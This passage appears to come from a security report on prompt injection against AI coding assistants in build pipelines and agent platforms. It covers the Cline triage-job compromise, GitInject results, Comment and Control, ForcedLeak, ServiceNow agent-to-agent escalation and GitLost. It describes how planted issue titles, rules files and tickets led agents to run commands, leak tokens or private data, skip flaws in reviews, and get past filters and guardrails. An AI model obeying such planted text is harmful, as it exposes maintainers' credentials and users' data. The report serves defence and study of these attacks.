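Even a correctly verified pin protects only the files in the package. Red Hat points out that a plugin can connect the assistant to an MCP server, whose operator can change what the server returns without changing the plugin. A pin also would not have covered the harmful program in the ClawHavoc case, because the program was downloaded separately from the skills. Reviewers therefore need to check what a plugin connects to and downloads as well as what it contains.

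### Why an assistant must not write its own settings

Many of an assistant's limits are settings, such as which commands need approval and which MCP servers it may use. Some products keep these settings in ordinary files, occasionally in the project folder the assistant edits. If the assistant can change them, one successful injection can remove the restrictions on everything the assistant does afterward. GitHub Copilot had this kind of flaw, described in Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability*, until an August 2025 patch required the user's approval before it could change security-relevant configuration files.

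The harness or the operating system has to prevent the assistant from changing its own settings, because an attacker who has steered the model can make it ignore an instruction to leave them alone. Either can keep settings outside the folders where the assistant may write, or require a confirmation that only a person can give. The protection also has to cover commands and other programs that the assistant runs, since they could change the settings too.

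A project can also come with hostile settings. Liu and colleagues describe a Claude Code flaw in which a poisoned configuration file ran code before the developer saw the dialog asking whether to trust the project. They also list flaws involving settings and configuration files in Codex, Cursor and the code editor Zed. To prevent this, the harness has to ignore a project's settings until the user accepts them.

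Rules files are harder to lock because developers often want an assistant to update them, for instance to record how to run a project's tests. An assistant that can edit these files freely can also copy an instruction from a stranger's bug report into one, and it will then follow that instruction in every later session. A harness can reduce this risk by showing the user the exact lines before saving them. If the team also keeps the file under version control, which records every change and its author, other developers can review the addition and reverse it.

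## Assistants in automated build and release pipelines

Protections that depend on a user's approval no longer apply when an assistant works in a pipeline, a set of automated jobs that test, build and publish software when a repository changes. GitHub's service for running these jobs is GitHub Actions. A project's maintainers write a workflow, a file listing a job's steps and the events that start it, and GitHub runs the job on a temporary machine called a runner.

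The steps in these pipelines used to be fixed programs, but many projects now include a step that calls an AI assistant to sort new issues, review proposed changes or repair failing tests. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) calls this arrangement an agentic workflow. AI companies supply ready-made steps, known as actions, for this purpose. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues counted the workflow files on GitHub that referred to these actions in September 2026. They found about 30,300 for Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action.

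### Jobs that a stranger can start

On a public project, a stranger can start a pipeline job by filing an issue or proposing a change. Guan (2026), in *Comment and Control*, contrasts this with attacks that must wait for a victim to use an assistant. In a pipeline, filing the issue is enough to make the assistant read it.

In a pipeline, nobody sees the assistant's tool calls as they happen, so nobody can refuse one. The owner of the Pacman repository had a chance to refuse the call that published the private text. A pipeline job keeps a log, but an attacker may already have the job's credentials by the time a maintainer opens it.

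A pipeline job can hold valuable credentials. GitHub gives each job a temporary token for the repository, maintainers usually add a paid API key for the model, and jobs that publish software hold publishing keys. By default, GitHub withholds stored secrets from a job that starts with a pull request from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository). Guan notes that some maintainers choose a trigger that supplies the secrets anyway. The default also doesn't cover issues, so a job that starts when a stranger files one can receive any secret named in its workflow.

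### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant and one of the products that Huang and colleagues tested. The weakness was in the company's own pipeline, which used Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming issues. The main accounts are Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026); *Clinejection* (2026) by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw; and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), in which Michael Bargury reconstructs the attack from public records.

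The flaw that Khan reported had four links:

1. Any GitHub user could start the triage job by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude had a shell, so it could run commands on the runner. If a title persuaded it to install a package, the package's author could run code there too.
3. The triage job shared a build cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. A build cache stores files so that later jobs don't have to download or build them again. Code running in the triage job could leave altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would load and run them.
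4. The nightly job held tokens for publishing to npm, the registry where programmers get JavaScript packages, and to two marketplaces for code editor extensions. The same tokens could publish Cline's main releases.

| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage job | Cline |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email | Khan |
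| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and gets no substantive reply | Khan |
| 28 January | An unknown account files an issue aimed at the triage job | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a suspicious way | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the job within 30 minutes and begins replacing its credentials | Cline |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan warns Cline | Khan |
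| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens | Khan |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes an altered version of Cline's command-line package on npm | Cline |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, and revokes the right token that day | Cline |

Cline's assurance of 11 February was wrong. The company had deleted the wrong npm token, and the page it used to check the deletion showed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked.

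The altered package differed from the previous version only in its version number and an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, the self-hosted assistant. Cline found no stolen user data and no unauthorised releases of its editor extensions. The security company StepSecurity detected the package at 11:40 UTC, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026). That was 14 minutes after publication, but the package remained the current version for about eight hours.

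*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* gives the best-known estimate of the incident's reach. The figure is plausible as a download count, because the package averaged around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. It is less reliable as a count of machines, because one developer or automated job can download a package repeatedly.

The damage was slight only because the thief chose to install OpenClaw, which is legitimate software. The thief could have used the same token to deliver a password stealer to the same people. Bargury objects to the low severity rating in Cline's advisory and would give the breach the highest possible rating.

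### How the thief probably got in

Cline confirms that the triage job was open to injection, that its npm token was exposed, and that someone used that token on 17 February. It says an attacker could use the route through the cache, but does not say how this thief obtained the token.

Khan found that several of the failed nightly jobs showed a distinctive trace of a cache-poisoning tool he had published. He concluded that somebody had tampered with the cache. He considered the triage job the most obvious way in, but said the first step was unclear.

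In an archive of public GitHub activity, Bargury found a deleted issue from an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation. Its title contained an instruction for the triage assistant to install a package, worded much like the ones Khan had used in his tests. Khan had run those tests on a public copy of Cline's repository.

If Bargury has the right account, its owner probably learned the method from the public test copy rather than from Khan's disclosure, which came 12 days after the issue appeared on 28 January. In that case, Cline could have prevented the theft by acting on the report it received on 1 January.

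Bargury has high confidence in this version of events, but the evidence has gaps. The script that the package would have fetched is gone, and no public record shows that Claude obeyed the title or connects the account to the publication three weeks later. Bargury also infers that the account's owner was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws for rewards, because the account had tried a different attack on a New Relic test repository the day before. The harmless payload would fit that motive, but the motive is a guess.

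The triage job is still the most likely way in, given the order of events. Khan showed that the first step could work, since Claude Opus 4.5 ran his test command in every attempt on the copy. He did not test on Cline's own repository, and he does not report running the whole chain from an issue to a stolen token.

### Which single change would have broken the chain

| Weak link | Change that would have broken it | What the change costs or leaves open |
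|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the job | Let only maintainers start it | Issues from strangers, which most need sorting, would have to wait |
| The assistant had a shell | Allow it only to read files and update issues | Injected text could still cause wrong labels or expose what the assistant reads |
| The triage and release jobs shared a cache | Build releases without a cache | Each release takes a few minutes longer |
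| Nightly tokens could publish main releases | Publish nightly versions under a separate name and account | Users of the nightly version remain exposed |
| The npm token stayed valid until somebody revoked it | Use short-lived credentials tied to the release job | An attacker running code inside that job could still publish during the run |
| Cline deleted the wrong token | Test whether the old token still works | A thief could have used it before 9 February |

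Khan recommended restricting the assistant's tools, keeping caches out of release jobs and separating the nightly credentials. Dropping the cache was the easiest change, and it would also have protected the release job from any other compromised job in the repository. Removing the shell would have stopped the attack before the stranger's code could run, and neither change depends on the model detecting an attack.

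Cline made both changes and removed the triage assistant. It also moved npm publishing to short-lived credentials and now checks revocations by testing the actual credential. Cline writes that giving a model a shell in such a job is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The mistake was easy to make because the triage job looked fairly safe on its own. It could read the code but not change it, and the only stored secret it received directly was the key for Claude. The publishing tokens belonged to another job, which trusted files that the triage job could alter. A maintainer who reviews permissions one job at a time would miss that connection.

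Aikido Security had publicly described the general pattern on 4 December 2025, 17 days before Cline added the job, and had advised maintainers to restrict agents' tools and keep untrusted text out of their prompts.

A similar chain turned up in another coding assistant, OpenAI's Codex, nine months after the Cline theft. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an attack that starts with an injection in the job that labels Codex issues. The attack then escapes the sandbox and uses the cache to move towards the Codex npm package. Sandboxing the assistant's shell therefore doesn't make it safe to share a cache with a release job.

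### Testing real workflows with GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test configurations other than the one in the Cline case, using GitHub itself. Each run creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, plants an attack in an issue or pull request, and lets GitHub run the job. GitInject then checks for effects such as a leaked token. When an attack targeted the assistant's judgement, a language model scored the review, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

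The tests covered five workflows. Two used Claude Code Action, one to review pull requests and the other to sort issues. The other three used Codex Action, Gemini CLI Action, and Cline's command-line assistant running OpenAI models. Eleven attacks were tested in 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 combinations succeeded with at least one model. A combination counted even if newer models resisted it, so 15 out of 23 is not a success rate. Each attack ran five times per model, and for a given model, all five runs of an attack had the same outcome.

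The most serious attacks used rules files. When an outsider proposes a change, the job downloads the proposed version of the project, including any rules file the outsider has added. The harness loads that file, so the assistant reviewing the change follows the outsider's instructions. In the attacks on developers' editors, the poisoned file was already part of the project, but here it takes effect before any maintainer has accepted it.

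Both rules-file attacks worked on seven of the nine models. They failed on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 but worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test. By contrast, attempts to steal data or sway a review through the text of an issue or pull request all failed on six of the nine models. The researchers also tested ten rewordings of each rules-file attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them succeeded in the rules file, but all failed in a pull request's description.

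One of the rules-file attacks needed neither credentials nor shell access. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a rules file claiming that a separate team reviewed that kind of code. Claude commented on other matters in its review but did not mention the flaw. Without the rules file, Claude reported it. An outsider could use this method to get flawed code past an automated reviewer, and a maintainer who relied on the review might merge it.

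Another attack was meant only to run up the project's bill. A very long pull request that included a request for a long answer cost the owner $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7, and the same attack worked on all four providers' assistants. The researchers estimate that 100 such pull requests would cost $32 to $111, which would be a nuisance for most companies.

In a Claude triage job as open as Cline's, requests planted in issues failed against all three Claude models when they asked the assistant to post a token or list private repositories. But Khan's request to install a helper package worked every time on Claude Opus 4.5. Installing a package is an ordinary chore, whereas a request to post a token is plainly suspicious. The models and the position of the text also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, a model that refuses to reveal a credential may run a command that lets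 someone else take it.

The test also has limits. Five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, and two rules-file attacks per model are too few to rank the models, which are no longer the newest. For Gemini, the researchers replaced the default trigger with one that gives secrets to jobs started from forks, an option that Google documents with a security warning. For Claude and Codex, they kept the ordinary trigger, under which GitHub normally withholds the key that such jobs need to call the model. Projects that use the ordinary trigger may therefore be less exposed to attacks by strangers than the results suggest.

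Even so, running the real workflows revealed attacks that simulations missed. Isbarov and colleagues compared GitInject with three benchmarks that imitate an agent's tools, using 69 matched cases. Of the 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, AgentDojo missed ten, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. The simulated machines lacked details of a real runner, such as the token that GitHub's standard download step leaves in a local file.

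### What the workflow defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against nine attacks delivered through pull requests. They also ran five legitimate review tasks to see which of them each defence would break.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed, of 5 | Attacks still successful, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Stop the download step from saving the GitHub token | 5 | 6 |
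| Restrict the assistant's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including rules files, before the assistant starts | 4 | 3 |
| Combine the three measures above | 4 | 2 |
| Run the assistant only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the assistant advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |

One line in the workflow prevents the token from being saved. Adding it broke nothing in the test, so there is little reason to leave it out. However, it protects only that token, and one of the remaining attacks took the model provider's key from elsewhere on the runner.

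Restricting tools stopped the thefts but not the misleading reviews, because an assistant can overlook a flaw without using a shell. Removing Markdown files stopped the tested rules-file attacks but also kept the assistant from reviewing documentation. This defense would miss instructions in other formats, and the providers keep adding formats that their assistants load. A safer version would load all the assistant's configuration from the project's main branch rather than from the proposed change.

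The trusted-author filter got a perfect score because every attacker in the test was an outsider, and the filter denies all outsiders the service. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run has a similar drawback, and once the maintainer approves, the assistant is as exposed as before. A maintainer who checks only the code might also miss an instruction in a rules file or a hidden comment.

The advice-only setting is the most misleading of these options. It usefully prevents the assistant from merging bad code automatically, but all nine attacks still achieved their original aims. Whoever makes the final decision may be relying on a review the attacker has shaped.

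### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Guan published a set of attacks he named Comment and Control, because the attacker both sends instructions and receives stolen data through GitHub. He first found the flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. He and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then showed that similar attacks worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

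A malicious pull request title made Claude run commands and post the job's credentials as a security finding. Issue comments led Gemini to publish its own API key. The Copilot attack used a comment hidden in an issue. A person had to assign that issue to Copilot, but would have seen only a harmless request. GitHub had protected Copilot with a filter for secrets, a credential scanner and a network firewall, and Guan got past all three.

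The vendors acknowledged the findings and paid small rewards: $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub. Their fixes were narrow. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic blocked one command and Google added warnings to Gemini's system prompt. Guan said both assistants still had broad access to tools. GitHub called the Copilot problem a known design limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

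Blocking a single command is a weak fix because other commands can reach the same information. Guan recommends instead that maintainers list the few tools a job needs and have the harness block everything else. He had not tried to fully defeat Anthropic's change, so his judgement of it rests on how the system works rather than on a new attack.

None of the three vendors issued a public advisory or a standard vulnerability number, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026). Guan told Lyons that he knew of users who had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Those users would not receive updates automatically, and without an advisory they might never learn that they needed them.

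Anthropic has updated its documentation to warn that the security review action is not hardened against prompt injection and should be used only on trusted pull requests. It also recommends requiring approval for all outside contributors. The advice is sound, but it rules out automatic review of strangers' code, where a security check might be most useful.

### The file-reading gap in Claude Code Action

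On 29 April, two weeks after Guan's post, Microsoft reported a related flaw in Claude Code Action to Anthropic, and it published its analysis in June. For jobs that outsiders could trigger, the action already ran shell commands in a sandbox and removed secrets from the information available to those commands. But its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could open a system file that listed the job's secrets, including the key for Claude.

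Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the theft in a test workflow. Their injected text presented the task as a compliance review. Claude read the key and reproduced it in a form that GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise. A real attacker would also have needed a way to receive the output, such as a public comment, a web request or a visible log.

Anthropic quickly fixed the flaw, releasing Claude Code 2.1.128 on 5 May with a file tool that refuses to open the sensitive system files. The fix protects every user who updates, but like the change after Guan's report, it blocks only one way to reach the key, which is still present in the job.

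Taking away an assistant's shell, as is usually advised, would have broken the Cline chain, but with this flaw, an assistant limited to reading files could still have exposed a secret. Maintainers also have to consider what each remaining tool can reach.

Microsoft recommends that no workflow combine three abilities: processing untrusted input, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. It calls this the Agents Rule of Two, since a workflow may have any two. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers harmful changes. In a pipeline, maintainers would have to apply it to connected jobs as a group, because Cline's triage job could reach the publishing tokens only through another job.

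Microsoft also points maintainers to the isolation methods in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, although Levi, in *GitLost*, found a way to make an agent in that product leak private repositories.

The vendors' own projects had weaknesses too. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security showed at the Black Hat conference in August how he had stolen pipeline secrets from the three tools' repositories. Meged used the default configurations. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the vendors shipped similar defaults to customers, who could have inherited the same exposure. These flaws are therefore hard to blame entirely on careless maintainers.

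### Attempts against public repositories

Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used assistants from several vendors. Some attackers hid instructions in comments that GitHub does not display. In the most detailed example, an issue disguised as a request for diagnostic features gave a bot step-by-step directions for editing a documentation page. The bot followed them and prepared a pull request containing hidden code. If a maintainer had merged it, the page could have stolen visitors' login sessions.

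That repository was a fork of a major documentation project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which instructions worked. Somebody outside a research team did get an assistant to follow the instructions, but Microsoft reports no theft from the project's visitors.

Attackers also target these jobs without using prompt injection. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments across 61 public repositories, most of them posted within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. Each contained a hidden shell command that would run only if a workflow pasted the text directly into a script, a step that involves no assistant. The security company Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases, but couldn't tell whether they had altered any code.

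Maintainers can fix that older flaw by passing the stranger's text to the script as a separate value. There is no equivalent for an assistant of either this fix or the parameterised query.

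## Agents on workflow automation platforms

Companies also run agents on workflow automation platforms, which carry out a series of steps when something happens, such as a customer filling in a form or an employee opening a support ticket. Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records, has an agent platform called Agentforce. ServiceNow, which companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work, has Now Assist. GitHub's Agentic Workflows runs agents in response to events in code repositories.

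A coding assistant on a programmer's machine inherits that programmer's access. On a workflow automation platform, one person may build the agent, another may give it a task, and a third may have written the text it reads. The platform therefore needs a rule about whose permissions apply to each tool call, and that rule largely determines what an attacker can reach through injected text.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

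An agent can act as the person asking. The platform checks each tool call against that person's permissions, so two employees who make the same request may get different results. Now Assist agents work this way unless an administrator changes the setting, according to the security company AppOmni.

An agent can run with the access of the person who built the workflow. The builder signs in to a database or an email account once, the platform stores the credential, and every later run uses it, no matter who starts the run.

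The third option is a service account, which belongs to a piece of software and has whatever permissions an administrator gives it. The temporary token that GitHub issues to each pipeline job is similar.

Suppose a furniture company has a public enquiry form on its website. An agent reads each submission, looks up the sender in the customer database and emails a reply. The database holds 50,000 records. Maria, a sales representative, can see the 400 customers in her region. Tom, who built the workflow, administers the database and can read or change everything in it. An outsider fills in the form and adds an instruction to include other customers' details in the reply.

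| The agent acts as | What the outsider's text can reach |
|---|---|
| Maria, who has asked it to deal with new enquiries | Her 400 customers |
| Tom, who built the workflow | All 50,000 records, which the agent could also change or delete |
| A service account that can read the whole database | All 50,000 records, but the agent cannot change them |
| A service account that can look up only the address typed on the form | One record at most |

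If the agent acts as the person asking, no employee can use it to see more than they already can. This protects the company from its own staff but not from the outsider, who gains whatever access Maria has, or Tom's if he is the one who asks the agent to deal with the enquiry. Acting as the person asking is also impossible if the form starts the agent automatically, since no employee has asked for anything.

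A service account can be the safest or nearly the most dangerous option, depending on its permissions. The narrow account in the last row takes more work to set up, and the company would have to widen its permissions if the agent took on new tasks.

The outsider has no right to see any record, but none of these arrangements limits the agent to the outsider's permissions. An agent limited this way would be safe, but it couldn't look anyone up.

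### ForcedLeak and the Salesforce enquiry form

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found a flaw in Agentforce that closely matches the furniture example. It named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on. Web-to-Lead puts a form on a company's public website and saves each submission as a lead, the record of a possible customer.

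An attacker could put instructions for Agentforce in a form. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that the agent carried them out later, when an employee was using it normally. The employee's request triggered the attack, but that doesn't establish whether the agent used the employee's permissions or those of a separate account. Those permissions would determine how much of the customer database an attacker could obtain.

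In ForcedLeak, as in CamoLeak, the data could leave through an image request, and Willison calls ForcedLeak a classic example of that kind of leak. Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked such requests, but its list of permitted addresses included a domain whose registration had expired. An attacker could have bought the domain and received customer data there.

Salesforce fixed the problem by enforcing a list of trusted addresses and securing the expired domain again, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports. This closed the route Noma had found for sending data out, but an agent could still follow instructions in a lead it read, and could do harm if it had permission to edit records or send email. The list also has to be kept accurate, because a trusted domain can become dangerous when it changes hands.

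ForcedLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and its score measures how much damage an attack could do rather than any damage that occurred.

### When one agent recruits another

In the Salesforce case, a single agent read the planted text and leaked the data. In Now Assist, an agent with few abilities can pass a task to one with more. Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, showed how an attacker could exploit this.

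Now Assist agents can cooperate even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. The platform groups agents into a team when an administrator publishes them to the same chat channel, and it marks each one as discoverable, so the others can send it work. Both settings are on by default. Costello notes that users often don't realise the platform has grouped their agents.

For the main test, he published two agents that ServiceNow supplies and made them available only to an administrator. One sorts IT tickets by reading their contents. The other can read, create and update records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. The attack had five steps:

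1. The ordinary user files a ticket. Its description includes instructions to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one.
2. The administrator uses the sorting agent on the new ticket, and the agent reads the description.
3. The sorting agent has no tool for copying the text, so the platform looks for a teammate that does.
4. The record-management agent reads the restricted ticket and copies its text into the ordinary user's ticket. ServiceNow allows this because the agents are running with the administrator's permissions.
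5. The ordinary user opens their own ticket and reads the restricted text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. He calls the technique second-order prompt injection because one user stores the instructions in a record and they take effect when another user's agent reads it.

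The handover in the third step turns one agent's output into another agent's instructions. ServiceNow's AiA ReAct Engine manages the work and delegates tasks, and its Orchestrator finds a suitable agent for each one. The sorting agent receives the attacker's words in a ticket, which it is supposed to treat as information. Once it accepts them as part of its job, it asks for help, and the record-management agent receives that request as a task.

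An agent has good reason to carry out a task the platform assigns it. Training a model to distrust the contents of tickets would not help the second agent unless the platform also told it that the request came from a ticket. The sorting agent may also rephrase the attacker's words when it asks for help, which would make a filter for suspicious wording less useful at this stage.

The handover also makes the usual advice to give each agent only the tools it needs less effective. The sorting agent had very limited tools, so an administrator who reviewed it alone would have seen little risk. But it could indirectly use the tools of every agent it could recruit, much as Cline's triage job could reach publishing tokens that belonged to another job. A narrow service account for the sorting agent would not have been enough either if the record-management agent kept a broad one. The platform would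 have to apply the first agent's limits to every agent that works on its behalf.

ServiceNow told Costello that these behaviours were intended, and it updated its documentation to explain them. In The Hacker News (2025), Costello calls the finding alarming because it is the expected result of certain default settings rather than a bug. He is right to be concerned, because a company normally learns about a bug through an advisory and receives a patch, whereas here each customer had to find the relevant settings and change them.

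Costello advises customers to put powerful tools in supervised mode, in which a person approves each action, and to divide agents into teams that each handle one kind of task. Separate teams would have stopped the attack at the third step, and they don't depend on anyone spotting a suspicious request. As Costello acknowledges, they can't stop an agent from obeying planted text, but they limit the agent to what its own team can do. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for ServiceNow agents. Costello built the product and also recommends it.

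### GitLost: a public issue and a private repository

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which entered preview in February 2026, lets maintainers describe a pipeline job in plain English. The software converts the description into an ordinary workflow in which an assistant, such as Claude or Copilot, does the work. In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) set out a security design based on isolation, restricted outputs and detailed logging.

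On 6 July, Levi, who leads research at Noma Security, published the attack he called GitLost. He had set up a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue, read the issue and posted a comment in response. The assistant could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. The attack ran as follows:

1. An outsider opens an issue in a public repository. It looks like a note from a sales executive after a customer meeting, with a few questions for the team. One of them asks about a file in a private repository.
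2. Somebody, or an automated rule, assigns the issue, and the job starts.
3. The assistant treats the questions as its task. It fetches the README, a project's introductory file, from both the public repository and the private one.
4. The job posts the assistant's answers as a comment on the issue, where anyone can read them.

The data took much the same path as in Invariant Labs' demonstration on GitHub's MCP server, but here no user had to ask an assistant to look at the issues. An outsider usually can't assign an issue, so this version depended on the organisation's staff or automation assigning it. Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers.

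The leak exposed little, because Levi's private repository was a test project whose README contained a title and a short description. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the same run also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README. The method would have worked as well on a more valuable file, provided that the assistant did not refuse to repeat its contents.

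### What GitHub's safeguards did

GitHub had expected prompt injection and built several layers of protection against it. Most of them worked as designed, but they guarded against other kinds of harm.

| Safeguard | What it restricts | Effect in the GitLost test |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changes to repositories | The assistant could not alter the private repository, but it only needed to read it |
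| Credentials kept away from the assistant | Theft of the credentials | The assistant could still use the access they gave |
| Network firewall | Contact with unapproved addresses | The data left in a GitHub comment |
| Safe outputs | The kinds of change a job can make | The workflow permitted a comment and set no limit on what it could reveal |
| Threat detection | Output that looks like an injection attempt, a leaked secret or malicious code | The comment went through |
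| Integrity filtering | Text from people with too little standing in the project | The assistant still received the planted text |

The safe outputs system keeps the assistant from writing to GitHub directly. The assistant proposes an action, and a separate job carries it out if the workflow's author has allowed that kind of action. Levi's published configuration allowed comments, and the system checked that the action was a comment but not whether the text came from a private repository.

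Threat detection was the layer with the best chance of catching the text. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes it as an automatic scan that runs after the assistant finishes and before the proposed action takes effect. But a README is mostly ordinary prose, so a scan for leaked secrets may find nothing wrong with it. To catch this leak, the scan would have needed information showing that the text came from a private repository and that the comment was public.

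Levi also writes that GitHub had guardrails against this attack, and that he tried variations until a one-word change got past them. The model then reframed its answer instead of refusing. His description suggests that the change affected the model itself, although some coverage says it got past the threat detection scan. In either case, a defence that one ordinary word can defeat can reduce the number of successful attacks, but it cannot reliably protect private code because an attacker can keep rewording the request.

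GitHub's own researchers had recognised this weakness. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls filtering by content "a cat-and-mouse game" in which attackers learn to rephrase their text. Integrity filtering selects material by who wrote it and whether a trusted person has vetted it. According to GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, the filter removes material by untrusted authors before the run starts.

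A strict setting should therefore have kept a stranger's issue away from the assistant. Levi's configuration file fills in the filter's level only when the job runs, so it doesn't show how strict the filter was in his test. A strict filter would also have made this workflow much less useful, since its purpose was to respond to issues. The trusted-author filter that Isbarov and colleagues tested had the same drawback.

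### Product flaw or customer configuration

Levi called GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Several developers disagreed in comments on Levi's public test. The workflow's declared permissions covered only the repository it ran in. To reach the private one, the researchers had created a personal access token, a credential that lets its holder act as the person who created it, and given it wider scope. The agent was using its builder's access, like the agent that acted as Tom. GitHub's documentation already advised users to limit access to the repositories a job needs. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* likewise describes a workflow with excessive permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording.

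The critics are right that the token's broad access caused the exposure. If the token had been limited to the public repository, the same issue would have produced no private text, however the attacker worded it. Levi's test doesn't show that an outsider could read private code in every organisation that uses the product.

Their argument doesn't excuse the failure of the guardrails, which GitHub offered as protection for when an assistant reads hostile text. The product also allowed a token for the whole organisation in a job that accepted text from strangers and replied in public. This risky combination is easy to create by accident, because a team might reasonably want an assistant to consult several repositories when it answers a question, and one token for the organisation is more convenient than one for each repository. GitLost therefore required both a mistake by the customer and a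 failure in the product. GitHub could have reduced the risk by warning maintainers about the combination when they set up the workflow.

GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish, but it did not answer questions from the news site The Register. Levi and his colleagues had proposed a note in the documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but The Next Web reported at the time that GitHub had not added it. The flaw received no entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

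Cross (2026) reports in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that nobody had confirmed a real attack by early September. This is slightly better evidence that no attack happened than it would be for most injection attacks, because the project's own assistant would post the stolen text in a public comment, where a maintainer or visitor could notice it. Still, a maintainer might delete the comment without reporting it, and it is unknown how many organisations have the risky combination of settings.

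GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the release covers every repository on GitHub's website, on free and paid plans. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that assistants have read-only access by default and that separate jobs make any changes. These protections do not cover custom jobs or workflows that give the assistant direct write access, so much of the security still depends on the person who configures each workflow.

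One response to GitLost would remove most of that dependence. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued that an agent answering the public should have no permissions that the person it is answering lacks. Under that rule, the assistant in the GitLost case could have read only public repositories. The rule suits an agent that answers questions about public code, but not the furniture company's agent, which has to look up records that the sender can't see.

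InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who argues that a private repository was safe only while all its readers were company employees. That overstates the change, since build programs have read private code for years, although they did not answer questions from strangers.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

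On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the company had replaced 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). One of Binance's AI tools played a part in the theft, but the public evidence does not establish that the thieves used prompt injection.

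Binance traced the theft to a fake job interview. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the breach began in June and grew through September and October. The attackers used a tampered software tool to reach engineers' computers and gained access to the systems of the people who develop Binance's wallets, the software that controls its cryptocurrency. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists an internal AI tool among the things the attackers used before the theft. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) reports that a compromised employee computer and the AI tool allegedly made the theft possible.

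An attacker who controls an employee's computer may be able to misuse an assistant without planting instructions for it to find. They can type requests as the employee or use the credentials that the assistant has stored. The words "used" and "compromised" in these accounts could describe either of these methods or planted instructions.

Whichever method the thieves chose, their access through the tool would have depended on the account it ran under. If it used the requesting employee's permissions, they could have reached only what that employee already could, though perhaps much faster. If it used a broad service account, they could have reached more of Binance's systems than the stolen computer alone allowed.

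## How well models resist injected instructions

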